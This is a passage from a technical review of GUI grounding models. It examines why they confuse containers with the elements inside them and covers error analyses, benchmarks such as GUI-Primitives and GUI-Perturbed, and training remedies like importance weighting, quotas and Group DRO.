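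Agreement among five models is much harder to explain that way, because in the same illustration it would happen about 0.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found such agreement in 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five models got wrong. They later used shared mistakes like these as training material.

The models share some habits, but the cause could be overlapping training data, an instruction that points to the wrong element, or two controls that look alike. A preference for small elements that came from the same training-data filters would produce this kind of agreement, but so would a confusing instruction or layout that has nothing to do with size.

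### Hiding parts of the screen

Knowing where a click landed doesn't reveal whether the model ever considered the right element. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAMI*, a separate project from *ConClick*, developed a method called the masked prediction distribution to find out. It works as follows:

1. Divide the screenshot into a grid and blank out some of the cells at random.
2. Give the model the altered screenshot with the original instruction, and record the point it predicts.
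3. Repeat this 300 times and plot all the points on the screenshot.

Clusters of points show where the model tends to click. If one cluster is on the target and another is on a distractor, the model had some ability to find the target but ranked it below the distractor. The process takes up to 20 minutes per example. The team considered Shapley values, a standard measure of how much each part of an input contributes to a result, but computing them took about ten hours per example.

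They applied the method to 50 errors that a model called TianXi-Action-7B had made on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Category | Errors | What went wrong | Example instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 7 (14%) | The model doesn't recognise the target | "Launchpad" |
| Precision bias | 10 (20%) | The model finds the target but its clicks are consistently off | "Zoom in plot" |
| Ambiguity bias | 27 (54%) | Similar regions or misleading meanings distract the model | "Show power options" |
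| Other | 6 (12%) | No clear pattern | |

Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for ambiguity bias (27 of 50 cases) runs from 40% to 67%. The team also defines the categories in words, with no numerical rule for deciding whether a cluster is offset or belongs to a different element.

The sample may not represent current models either. TianXi-Action-7B scored 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it got about 760 examples wrong. A model in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) scored 92.4%, so it got only about 120 wrong. Those errors could have a different mix of causes.

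None of the categories refers to size, and errors involving containers could easily end up in the wrong one. If the user means the "Buy" button and the model chooses the card that contains it, the clicks will gather at the card's centre, 179 pixels from the button's centre. Because the clicks are consistently off in the same direction, the error looks like precision bias, although the model chose the wrong element. If the user means the card and the model chooses the button, the click still lands inside the card and counts as a success, so this mistake can't be among the 50 errors.

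A researcher could adapt the method to nested elements by starting from successful clicks. If the instruction means the card and the points gather on the button, the researcher would then blank out the button. If the model had been uncertain between the card and the button, the points might move to the card's centre. If it favours small elements, they might move to the title. The picture would still be a problem because it covers the card's centre. Blanking out the button also changes how the card looks, so the researcher would need to compare the result with those from equally large blanks elsewhere on the card.

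*BAMI* attributes ambiguity bias to the way models write coordinates. If the correct coordinate is 789, the answer 189 has only one wrong digit but is off by 600 units, while 801 has three wrong digits but is off by only 12. The paper argues that training on digits favours answers that share digits with the correct one over answers that are close to it on the screen.

Wrong digits may account for some large misses, but they can't be the main cause of clicks on distractors. A wrong first digit would move the click a long way in an arbitrary direction, so it would land on another element about as often as a random click does. Zhang and colleagues' results for *ConClick* show that wrong clicks hit elements far more often than that, and that different models hit the same ones. Misleading labels or icons explain both findings better. The argument about digits also can't explain a preference for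 elements of a particular size, because it applies equally to the coordinates of large and small elements.

*BAMI*'s remedy includes a step in which another model chooses between two candidate boxes, following written rules. None of the rules in *BAMI* mentions the size of an element. Most concern function, such as the rule to prefer interactive elements to static text. But the prompt also ranks the contents of a box from best to worst:

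1. An icon together with its text
2. A complete icon alone
3. A complete piece of text alone
4. Several elements in one box, or an incomplete element

The first place in this ranking favours a whole button over its icon, which helps with boxes that cover only half of a button. The last place counts against containers. A box around the kettle's card holds a picture, a title and a button, so the rule ranks it below a box around the title alone, even if the user asked for the card. The prompt also tells the model to consider the user's actual goal, which may override the ranking. *BAMI* reports box-hit accuracy, which doesn't measure how often the ranking led the model to pick a child element.

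### Errors that come from training history

An error analysis can also start from a conjecture about what a model saw in training. Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-GUI*, built a system in which one model narrows the screenshot to a promising area, another rewrites the instruction, and a grounding model makes the click. They describe three kinds of failure without counting them:

- The first model fixates on a conspicuous but wrong area, especially on screens with many similar elements, and keeps returning to it.
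- The grounding model repeats a habit from its training. If it often saw a three-dots menu that meant "settings", it may click the three dots even when the instruction and the program clearly call for a gear icon.
- The rewritten instruction is too specific. "Save the document" might lead the model to a floppy-disk icon, but "Click the button labeled 'Save'" makes it look for a word that isn't there.

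The habit with the three-dots menu is the example closest to the subject here, because Kwak and colleagues attribute it to the make-up of the training data. But they infer this cause from the model's behaviour and don't report how often the training data for their grounding model, UI-TARS-72B, paired the three dots with "settings". The two icons in the example are also usually about the same size, so it shows how a learned preference might look but isn't evidence of a preference for small elements.

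In failures collected from a complete agent, an over-specific instruction can look like a bias in the grounding model. If a planner or a rewriting step changes "the blue kettle" into "the title 'Blue kettle'", the grounding model will click the title because the instruction now names it. The error log should therefore store both the user's request and the exact words that the grounding model received.

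### Counting confusions between containers and child elements

To measure small-element bias in the container case, a researcher has to examine all the predictions, including those that box-hit scoring accepts. The simplest approach is to use a model that returns boxes and match each predicted box to the element with the highest IoU. A box that doesn't reach an IoU of 0.5 with any element goes into a separate group.

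The tally should also include only instructions for which several human readers agree on the level. Otherwise, an imbalance could be a reasonable response to unclear wording.

The following figures are invented. They assume that each container has three child elements, like the kettle's card.

| What the instruction means | Instructions | Correct element | Wrong level | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
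| A container | 100 | 58 | 30 chose a child element | 12 |
| A child element | 900 | 801 | 36 chose the container | 63 |

Dividing the errors by the number of instructions of each kind gives an error rate of 30% when a container was meant and 4% when a child element was meant. The raw counts seem to show a slight preference for containers, since the model wrongly chose a container 36 times and a child element only 30 times, but nine times as many instructions were meant for a child element.

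That comparison exaggerates the bias, because a container has three child elements that the model could choose by mistake, while each child element has only one container. A model with no preference about size would choose each wrong element equally often. If it chose the container 4% of the time when a child element was meant, it would choose each of the three child elements 4% of the time when the container was meant, or 12% in total. The model actually chooses a child element 30% of the time, two and a half times as often.

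Sampling error affects both figures. By the Wilson method, which Yuan and colleagues used for their audit, the 95% interval for 30 out of 100 is 22% to 40%. The interval for the baseline, three times 36 out of 900, is 9% to 16%. The excess is therefore 18 percentage points, with a combined interval of 9 to 28. If the figures were real, they would be fairly strong evidence that the model is biased towards child elements, but they wouldn't show why, since containers might just be harder to recognise.

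Box-hit scoring would hide nearly all of this, because clicks at the centres of the same boxes would score about 88% on containers and 89% or slightly more on child elements.

The interval assumes the errors are independent, which they often aren't. Cards in the same shop look alike, and a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. Suppose one shop supplied 20 of the container instructions and 14 of the 30 errors. Without that shop, the model chose a child element in 16 of 80 cases, or 20%. The excess over the baseline shrinks to 8 points, and its interval, from about −1 to 19, includes zero. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem on the live applications by resampling whole pages when they calculated their intervals. For nested elements, resampling whole applications or websites would be safer, because one design can repeat across hundreds of pages.

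## How do controlled tests separate a shortcut from ordinary difficulty?

Counting a model's errors can show that it picks child elements too often, but not why. Besides being larger than buttons, containers may appear on more crowded screens, and users may describe them in vaguer words. Either difference could make a model fail on containers even if it had no preference for small elements.

Suppose a model finds 90% of targets on sparse screens and 60% on crowded ones, regardless of target size. If 80% of a benchmark's cards but only 20% of its buttons are on crowded screens, the model scores 66% on cards and 84% on buttons, an 18-point gap caused entirely by crowding.

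One partial remedy is to compare targets of similar size. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* does this for three models on ScreenSpot-Pro. The smallest model found 55.0% of all icons, and the two larger ones found 88.6% and 90.2%. Among the 418 icons whose shorter side was between 16 and 32 pixels, the smallest model found 53.1% and the larger two each found 89.0%. So tiny targets don't fully explain the smallest model's trouble with icons. But icons of similar size can differ in their surroundings and in how the instruction is worded, so a stronger test keeps the screenshot the same and changes one thing at a time.

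### Two instructions for one screenshot

A minimal pair is a pair of test items that differ in one respect. In grounding, the two items share a screenshot but have instructions with different targets. For the shop page, the instructions could be "Select the whole card for the blue kettle" and "Click the button in the card for the blue kettle". A model that relies on a shortcut gives the same answer to both.

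The table shows how four imaginary models would do if they returned boxes and each box had to match the right element.

| Model | Instructions answered correctly | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the wording | 100% | 100% |
| Always chooses the button | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses between the card and the button | 50% | 25% |
| Understands both but misses half the time at random | 50% | 25% |

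The last three models have the same accuracy, but only the one with the shortcut never gets both halves of a pair right. The other two differ in their errors, since the guesser's wrong answers all land on the other half's target, while those of the model with poor aim land on neither element.

Under box-hit scoring, the model that always chose the button would score 100% on both measures. Tests of nested elements therefore need to have the model answer with a box, or in some other form that shows which level it chose.

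### GUI-Primitives

*GUI-Primitives* applies this method to seven spatial relations, using 497 pairs of items (994 items). Both items in a pair name the same reference element, called the anchor, but give different relations to it, such as "left of" and "right of". In about half of the pairs, other words change too. The screenshots for 290 items come from UI-Vision, and a program drew the other 704. Five people checked a sample of 196 items and discarded 11. On the rest, they chose the correct box from the two candidates 96.9% of the time.

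The 19 models did far worse, although they had to find the element unaided instead of choosing between two boxes. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, scored 31.3%. Most clicks hit neither candidate:

| Relation | On the target | On the other candidate | On neither | Target's share of clicks on a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
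| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Same row or column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Containment | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |

For the first three relations, when a model clicked one of the candidates, it usually chose the right one. On the checked sample, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked a candidate on 62 of 185 items, and 60 of those clicks were correct. It had more trouble finding the candidates than telling them apart.

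The containment results, by contrast, are compatible with models ignoring the relation altogether. Only 157 clicks hit either candidate, and 55% of those were on the target, with a 95% interval of 47% to 62%. A looser rule, which counts clicks close to a candidate, gives 54% of 1,680 clicks. That excess over half would be statistically significant if the clicks were independent, but the 142 containment items share only four anchors.

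A model can score near 50% either by guessing between the candidates or by always choosing the inner one. To tell these apart, one would have to split the clicks by which element the instruction meant. *GUI-Primitives* reports that split for left and right but not for containment. It does show one pair on which models repeatedly clicked the inner element for both instructions, as they would with a small-element bias. But the case studies were chosen from pairs that the strongest models mostly failed, so this example can't show how common the pattern is.

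These pairs also probably don't test a parent against its child. The main description contrasts an element inside a panel with one outside it, but a caption describes the candidates as an inner element and the parent that contains it. If the caption were literally true, every click on the inner element would also be inside the parent's box. Yet the benchmark's checks require boxes that don't overlap, and none of the 18,886 predictions fell inside both. The pairs probably test whether a model understands "inside", which is a different skill from choosing the right level of the element tree.

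### Clicks on the element that the instruction names

One common error could be mistaken for a preference for small elements. In what *GUI-Primitives* calls anchor collapse, a model is told to click the element above "Replace" but clicks on or very near "Replace" itself. This accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. Similarly, if a model is told "Select the card that contains the 'Buy' button" and clicks the button, it may prefer small elements, or it may have gone to the element that the instruction names. A fair test of containers therefore needs some instructions that don't mention a child element.

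Models also sometimes clicked in nearly the same place for both halves of a pair. This happened in 37% of failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 24% for GPT-5. Clicks counted as close if they were within a tenth of the screenshot's shorter side, or 108 pixels on the shop's page. Neighbouring rows in a list can be closer than that, so the count may include some pairs in which the model did respond to the wording.

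In nearly all results, models got both halves of a pair right less often than their average accuracy would predict. If its answers to the two halves are independent, a model that is right 30% of the time on each should get both right 9% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some models ignored the relation, but it also occurs when one half is harder than the other. A model that scores 50% on "left of" and 10% on "right of" also averages 30%, but gets both right only 5% of the time.

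When the developers drew numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, so it had mostly failed to find the elements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 22% to 57% and OS-Atlas-7B from 10% to 52%, but those gains are less impressive because choosing between the two marks at random would give 50%.

The developers also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the correct screenshots. Its accuracy fell from 22.0% to 14.8%, about two thirds of the original, when they swapped in a screenshot from another item of the same type, and to 6.5% when they used a blank image. Most of the screenshots share a fixed layout, with a toolbar at the top and a sidebar on the left, so the model could probably do fairly well by guessing where such elements usually are.

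The effect of target size is harder to assess. Across all models, accuracy was 9.2% on the largest quarter of targets and 2.2% on the smallest. The developers warn that size and image source are confounded, because the median target fills 1.3% of a program-drawn screenshot but 0.05% of a real one. Real screenshots are also harder in other ways, and 96% of clicks on them hit neither candidate.

### A leftward bias and its possible causes

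Fifteen of the 19 models did better when the target was to the left of the anchor than when it was to the right, and the gap averaged 17 points across all 19. When a click hit one of the candidates, it was correct 97% of the time for "left of" and 72% for "right of". The 72% is still well above half, so the models did respond to the words.

The developers conjecture that interfaces in Western languages have more of their main controls on the left. This fits the shortage of right-hand targets that Zhang and colleagues found in the web data for Phi-Ground. If the conjecture were correct, the leftward bias would be a precedent for small-element bias, since both would come from the mix of targets in the training data. Several findings count against such a simple explanation.

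*Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking them to describe pairs of ordinary photographs placed side by side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left photograph first in 97% of cases, and so did a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is read from right to left. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how models encode positions, but they didn't test this. The order in which a model describes things is also only loosely related to where it clicks. When the pairs were interface screenshots instead, some models favored the right side, judging by the length of their descriptions.

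The three models tested in *GUI-Perturbed* were more accurate on "right" instructions than on "left" ones, the reverse of the pattern in *GUI-Primitives*. Neither result is strong evidence about accuracy on the left or right half of the screen, because an element to the right of its anchor can still be near the left edge. A shortage of targets on the right side of the screen therefore wouldn't necessarily make "right of" harder.

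Absolute position needs a separate test. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted the same icons at 1,600 positions on each of ten screenshots and recorded where models failed to find them. GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weak towards the right, as expected from the web data. But Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B had only a few scattered weak spots. A single skew in the data can't easily explain such different patterns.

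These weak regions affect real tasks. Li and colleagues shifted ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots so that a target moved into a model's weak region, and accuracy fell by 17.6 points on average. Shifts that kept the target in the same type of region changed accuracy by less than a point. The target and the instruction stayed the same, so the drop came from the target's position and not from a difficult icon or vague wording.

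### GUI-Perturbed

Small-element bias could be tested in the same way, by changing either the screen or the wording. *GUI-Perturbed* changes each separately. It takes 390 steps from archived web pages and renders each page in four ways: unaltered, with shuffled buttons and new styles, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. Each target has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

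UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning on clicks.

| Model | Direct instructions | Relational instructions | Points lost at 70% zoom, direct | Points lost at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 3.6 | 7.9 |

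Relational wording lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. Target size and crowding can't explain the drop, because the screenshot and target were the same for both instructions. Some failures may reflect ordinary difficulty, since a relational instruction requires an extra step, but others look like shortcuts. In one example, the model had to click the "First Name" text box but clicked the label above it, probably because the label's words matched the instruction.

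The further training on interfaces improved direct accuracy but lowered relational accuracy by ten points. The later reinforcement learning raised relational accuracy by 31 points. The developers think this suggests that supervised fine-tuning can damage spatial reasoning and that reinforcement learning can repair it. But each step changed both the data and the method, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

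The zoom result is harder to interpret because zooming out both moves the target and shrinks it. The loss was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, compared with one of 12 for new styles and none for smaller text. The developers conclude that models remember absolute positions, and they report clicks on elements that had moved into the target's old place. But ordinary difficulty with small targets might cause much of the loss, since the "Buy" button would shrink from 100 by 40 pixels to 70 by 28, about half its area. Moving the page without shrinking it would separate the two explanations.

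New styles changed whether the click was correct in 14.9% of cases, nearly as often as zooming did (15.5%). The effect was less visible in average accuracy, which hardly moved because 378 answers went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Changing the share of containers in the training data could also alter many answers without much effect on the overall score.

The developers then tried to fix the failures by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total.

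| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unaltered pages | Points lost at 70% zoom, direct | Points lost at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 examples, all alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 examples, all alterations, apparently one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 examples, all alterations, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 examples from public datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

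None of the versions improved on the starting model, and the model trained on 25,000 examples for three passes did worse than the one trained on 6,500. In the worst reported case, accuracy on direct instructions for zoomed-out pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. *GUI-Perturbed* attributes the decline to scale, but most of the decline did not occur in the version that apparently saw the 25,000 examples only once, so repetition is at least as good an explanation. The mix of alterations also differed, because five of every eight examples in the larger set had new styles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether more data helps, since several things changed at once.

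### Many descriptions of one element

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the screenshot and target the same and varied only the description. Their GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark has 100 Windows screenshots with one target each, and 1,712 instructions, about 17 per target. The same icon might be described as "the Pictures button" or "the icon between Table and Online Pictures".

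If a model gives the points *c*₁ to *c*ₖ for *k* descriptions of one element, and *c̄* is their average position, its sensitivity is

(1/*k*) Σ |*c*ᵢ − *c̄*| / *d*,

where *d* is the diagonal of the target's box. A score of zero means that every description led to the same point. The point could still be wrong, since a model that always clicked the corner of the screen would also score zero. Jandial and colleagues therefore also report how many clicks missed the target.

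| Model | Missed with varied descriptions | Missed with typos, synonyms and paraphrases | Missed with the window shrunk onto a desktop background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% | 54.8% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 87.9% |

Changes to the phrasing, such as typos and synonyms, did little harm, but describing the element by different features caused many misses. The comparison overstates this difference, because the phrasing changes were made to the clearest instruction for each element. A separate analysis still found that models missed more often as descriptions became less specific, and did worst when the description gave only a position. If a benchmark has one instruction per element, readers could therefore blame the element for misses caused by an unusually hard description.

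The last column has the same ambiguity as the zoom test, since a window on a desktop background is smaller and has more around it. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* reports controlled experiments in which models recognised the target well enough but lost track of it on cluttered, high-resolution screens. Losing the target in this way is ordinary difficulty rather than a preference for any kind of element.

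The benchmark can't reveal a bias toward small elements. Jandial and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the instructions and found it unreliable on small elements, so they chose targets partly for their visibility and area. They also discarded boxes that held several elements, which would exclude most containers.

They then built an agent that searches for instructions a model gets wrong. It starts with instructions that work, asks GPT-4.1 why they were easy, and writes harder ones, for up to ten rounds. A final check removes instructions that describe the element incorrectly. The agent's success rate, meaning the share of failure-causing instructions that were valid descriptions of the target, was as high as 84% in tests on 50 screenshots with two models.

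Such an agent could look for wordings that make a model switch from the card to the button. It would show that such failures exist, but not how common they are, because it keeps only the instructions that cause them. Many failures are also specific to one model. Valid instructions that made UGround-V1-7B fail also made Jedi-7B fail 75% of the time, but Operator only 12.5%.

### The missing causal test

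These benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show which part of the training caused a failure. Finding the cause requires an experiment on the training data. No published study seems to have done this for containers, but Li and colleagues did it for position. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to find an icon on synthetic screens and left out examples from part of the screen. When they left out a range of horizontal or vertical positions, accuracy over the whole screen was 94.4% or 95.3%. When they left out a region defined by both coordinates, accuracy was 77.4%, and adding examples from that region raised it to 94.1%. Phi-3.5-Vision showed the same pattern, with 53.9% for the missing region.

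A gap in the training data can cause failures in the same place, but the models did better when they had been trained on each coordinate separately. Similarly, a model trained on large elements and nested elements might still be able to select a container such as a card, even if none of its training targets were cards.

The equivalent test for containers would have these steps:

1. Start with pages whose code records the parent and children of every element, as in *ScreenParse*. Write instructions for cards and for the elements inside them, including ambiguous ones such as "Select the blue kettle".
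2. Fine-tune copies of one model on versions of this data that keep 100%, 50%, 10% or none of the container examples. Keep everything else the same, including the number of training steps.
3. Replace the removed examples so that every set has the same size. In one series, use large elements with nothing inside them, such as banners. In another, use small ones.
4. Have each model return boxes for pages from websites and programs that it hasn't seen, and match each box to the element with the highest IoU.

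Every card in the test should come with three instructions: "Select the whole card for the blue kettle", "Click the button in the card for the blue kettle" and "Select the blue kettle". The first two have a clear answer, but a group of people should say what they would mean by the third. Since "blue kettle" is also the card's title, a model could select the title just by matching words. To rule this out, some instructions should identify the card by its position instead, such as "the second card in the top row".

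Suppose the ambiguous instructions mean the card 60% of the time, and the filter keeps all the child elements. By the retention formula, the model should then give the card a probability of 60% if the filter also keeps every container, 43% if it keeps half, 13% if it keeps a tenth and 0% if it keeps none. The researcher should sample several answers to each instruction to see this gradual change, because the model's most likely answer would switch abruptly from the card to a child element.

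The two series of replacements separate the effects of size and nesting. If the bias appeared only when small elements replaced the containers, the likely cause would be the share of small targets. If it also appeared when banners replaced them, the cause would be the lack of container examples in training.

A difference between two models could also be due to chance. If one model wrongly chooses the child on 20% of cards and the other on 30%, the researcher would need about 290 cards for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the answers are independent. With ten cards from each website and a correlation of 0.2 between cards on the same site, the number rises to about 820. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

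To test other causes, the researcher would measure the model before any fine-tuning, then train each fine-tuned version with reinforcement learning, using either a box-hit or an IoU reward. The image encoder, which turns pixels into the model's internal representation, needs separate checks, such as comparing results on cards drawn with strong and faint borders.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
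| The model chooses child elements more often as fewer containers remain, and doesn't when all remain | Data selection |
| This happens only with ambiguous wording | The filter changed the model's guess about what users mean |
| It also happens with "the whole card" | The model didn't learn to recognise or outline containers |
| The bias appears after reinforcement learning with a box-hit reward but not with IoU | The reward |
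| The bias is strong with faint borders and disappears with clear ones, whatever the data | The image encoder |
| The bias is present before fine-tuning and is about equally strong in every version | The base model |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A base model might start with a mild preference for small elements that filtering makes stronger. The increase from one version to the next would then measure the filter's effect. If that effect is real, training on data that keeps all the containers but removes most child elements should push the model toward containers.

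The researcher should repeat the test on several base models, because similar data don't always produce similar biases. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied language models that favour certain letters in multiple-choice tests. When the correct answers were spread evenly over four letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, showed no consistent preference, which is evidence against the explanation that some letters are correct more often in the training data.

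Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training data interact with the order of the examples, the model's size and the training settings. They didn't count the letters in the training data, so their result doesn't rule out an influence from the data. But it means that a filter might create a small-element bias in one model and not in another, and that finding two biased models whose data went through the same filter wouldn't prove that the filter caused either bias.

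## Can changing the training data or objective remove the bias?

If a data filter has made containers too rare, a developer can make the remaining ones count for more through importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight during training. The weight that undoes the filter is the inverse of the fraction of that kind of example that the filter kept.

In the running example, the filter kept 10% of the cards and 60% of the child elements, which lowered the card's share of ambiguous instructions from 0.6 to 0.2. The weights are therefore 1/0.1 = 10 for a card and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for a child element. The 60 surviving cards then count as 600 examples and the 240 child elements count as 400, so the card's share is 0.6 again.

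No published study seems to have tried this on containers. The size-based weights in GUI-G1 go the other way and favour small targets.

### What the weights cost

Weighting makes training noisier, because 60 cards now stand in for 600 and anything odd about them counts ten times. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted examples that would produce an equally precise average:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (60 × 10² + 240 × 1.67²) = 150.

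So the filter cut 1,000 examples to 300, and the weights make those 300 about as informative as 150.

Weighting also gives wrong labels more influence. If 6 of the 60 surviving cards have bad boxes, they supply 2% of the training signal before weighting and 6% after it. Some datasets have much higher error rates. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of computer-use agents, reports that in some segments of *Jedi*, a collection of 4 million synthetic examples by Xie, Deng and colleagues, seven out of ten labels point to the wrong place. Giving such a segment ten times the weight would mostly teach the model errors.

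The retention rate should also exclude examples that the filter was right to remove. Suppose half of the original 600 cards were detection errors, and the filter removed all of them. It kept 60 of the 300 genuine cards, or 20%, so the right weight is 5 and the true share of cards is 300/700, or 43%. A weight of 10, calculated from all 600 cards, would make the model favour cards too much.

Reweighting training examples can't restore an element type that the filter removed entirely, because no examples of that type remain. It therefore can't bring back the containers missing from Phi-Ground's web data, where a rule deleted any box that enclosed several others.

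The same problem can affect an element type that keeps some examples after filtering. If a filter deletes every card that a weaker model got right, only the hard cards, which that model missed, remain. Giving each of them a weight of 10 restores the total, but the easy cards are still missing. The developer has to prevent this during filtering, for example by keeping a random tenth of the examples that the filter would delete. If 540 of the 600 cards are easy, this leaves 54 easy cards with a weight of 10 and 60 hard cards with a weight of 1, for a weighted total of 600.

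### When a quota works better

A quota sets the number of containers in each batch instead of giving them more weight in the loss. Suppose the model trains on batches of 30 examples drawn at random from the filtered data. An average batch has six cards, but three or nine would not be unusual, and the cards' share of the weighted loss would then be 40% or 72%. A quota of 18 cards per batch keeps their share at 60%. Each card still appears six times as often as each child element, so the model may memorise the cards instead of learning from them.

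A better approach is to set quotas for cards and child elements before filtering. A developer who wants 300 difficult examples could take the 180 hardest cards and the 120 hardest child elements, instead of applying one difficulty threshold to everything. This triples the number of cards without needing weights or recorded retention rates, and the developer can choose the share of cards to match how often users mean the card. In reinforcement learning with a box-hit reward, neither quotas nor weights help if every attempt lands on the card, because all attempts then get the same reward and their advantages are zero, whatever the weight.

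Developers already use quotas for other imbalances. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to reason and act, removed some phone tasks and some early steps of tasks, many of which start from the same few screens, leaving 40,000 steps for reinforcement learning. *ZonUI-3B* (2025) found that training on equal numbers of phone, web and desktop examples worked slightly better than keeping the original proportions.

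Discarding surplus examples to meet a quota may barely reduce accuracy. In *ZonUI-3B*, training on 119,400 examples from one web dataset gave 82.9% on ScreenSpot, and training on 16,100 examples from the same dataset gave 82.8%. For *GoClick*, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they included all of one web source with over 2 million short-description examples. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because too many of the source's pages were plain text.

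The best evidence for filling a specific gap in the training data concerns screen positions. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li and colleagues cropped and padded training screenshots from Click-100k to move targets into the regions where Qwen3-VL-8B was weak, then compared the result with random crops.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Click-100k | 59.5% |
| Click-100k with random shifts | 60.4% |
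| Click-100k with shifts into weak regions | 61.5% |

The targeted shifts beat the random ones by 1.1 points, or about 17 instructions, a modest gain but larger than the reported spread for either method (0.3 to 0.4 points). Containers would need a different kind of augmentation, since moving a card around the screen doesn't create an instruction that refers to the card.

### Why weights can lose their effect

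Importance weights have had little lasting effect in some large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a range of networks with different importance weights. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded if the network could fit all its training examples. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

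The intuition is fairly simple. Let *m* be the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. Once *m* is large, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to e^−*m*. A weight of 10 turns this into

10 e^−*m* = e^−(*m* − 2.3),

because ln 10 is 2.3. The weight therefore acts like a demand for 2.3 extra units of margin. This matters a lot when margins are around 3 and hardly at all when they have grown to 50. They keep growing during long training, because the loss never quite reaches zero.

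*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the reported failures of importance weighting all involved losses with this exponential shape, so other losses might behave differently. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists early stopping as another factor, since the weights have the most influence early in training.

These results come from classifiers, and it isn't clear how far they apply to grounding models. A model that sees millions of examples once or twice probably doesn't fit all of them, so weights should keep working. If the model can't tell two kinds of example apart, it can't answer both correctly, and the best it can do is match their weighted proportions. The risk is greatest with a small set of containers that the model sees many times. It could memorise those 60 cards and still choose the child element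 on a page it hasn't seen.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can let them follow the model's mistakes. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max(average loss on containers, average loss on child elements).

If containers have the higher loss, Group DRO concentrates training on them until the two groups' losses are level. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites large reported gains for the worst group on two image datasets and one language dataset, provided the group labels are correct. But it also warns that a large network can memorise the minority group, which makes the training loss very low without removing the shortcut. The 2021 work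 on interpolating classifiers likewise cites experiments in which Group DRO helped only with regularisation.

Group DRO would require labels showing which targets are containers, and many datasets don't have them. It would also give too much weight to bad labels, because a group full of misplaced boxes keeps a high loss however well the model understands the instructions.

Training for the worst group also causes a problem when instructions are ambiguous. If the model gives the card a probability of *q*, the loss is −ln *q* on card examples and −ln(1 − *q*) on button examples. Minimizing the larger loss gives *q* = 0.5, regardless of how often users mean the card. That would be better than 0.2 if users mean the card 60% of the time, but it would create a strong bias towards containers if they mean it 5% of the time. It is therefore safer to use this method only on instructions that make clear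 whether the user means the container or an element inside it.

### Examples that make the level clear

New examples can add cases that the training data lacks, which reweighting existing examples can't do. The most useful are probably minimal pairs like those used for testing, such as "Select the whole card for the blue kettle" and "Click the button in the card for the blue kettle". Because each instruction has a clear answer, including equal numbers of both kinds doesn't misrepresent what users mean by vaguer wording.

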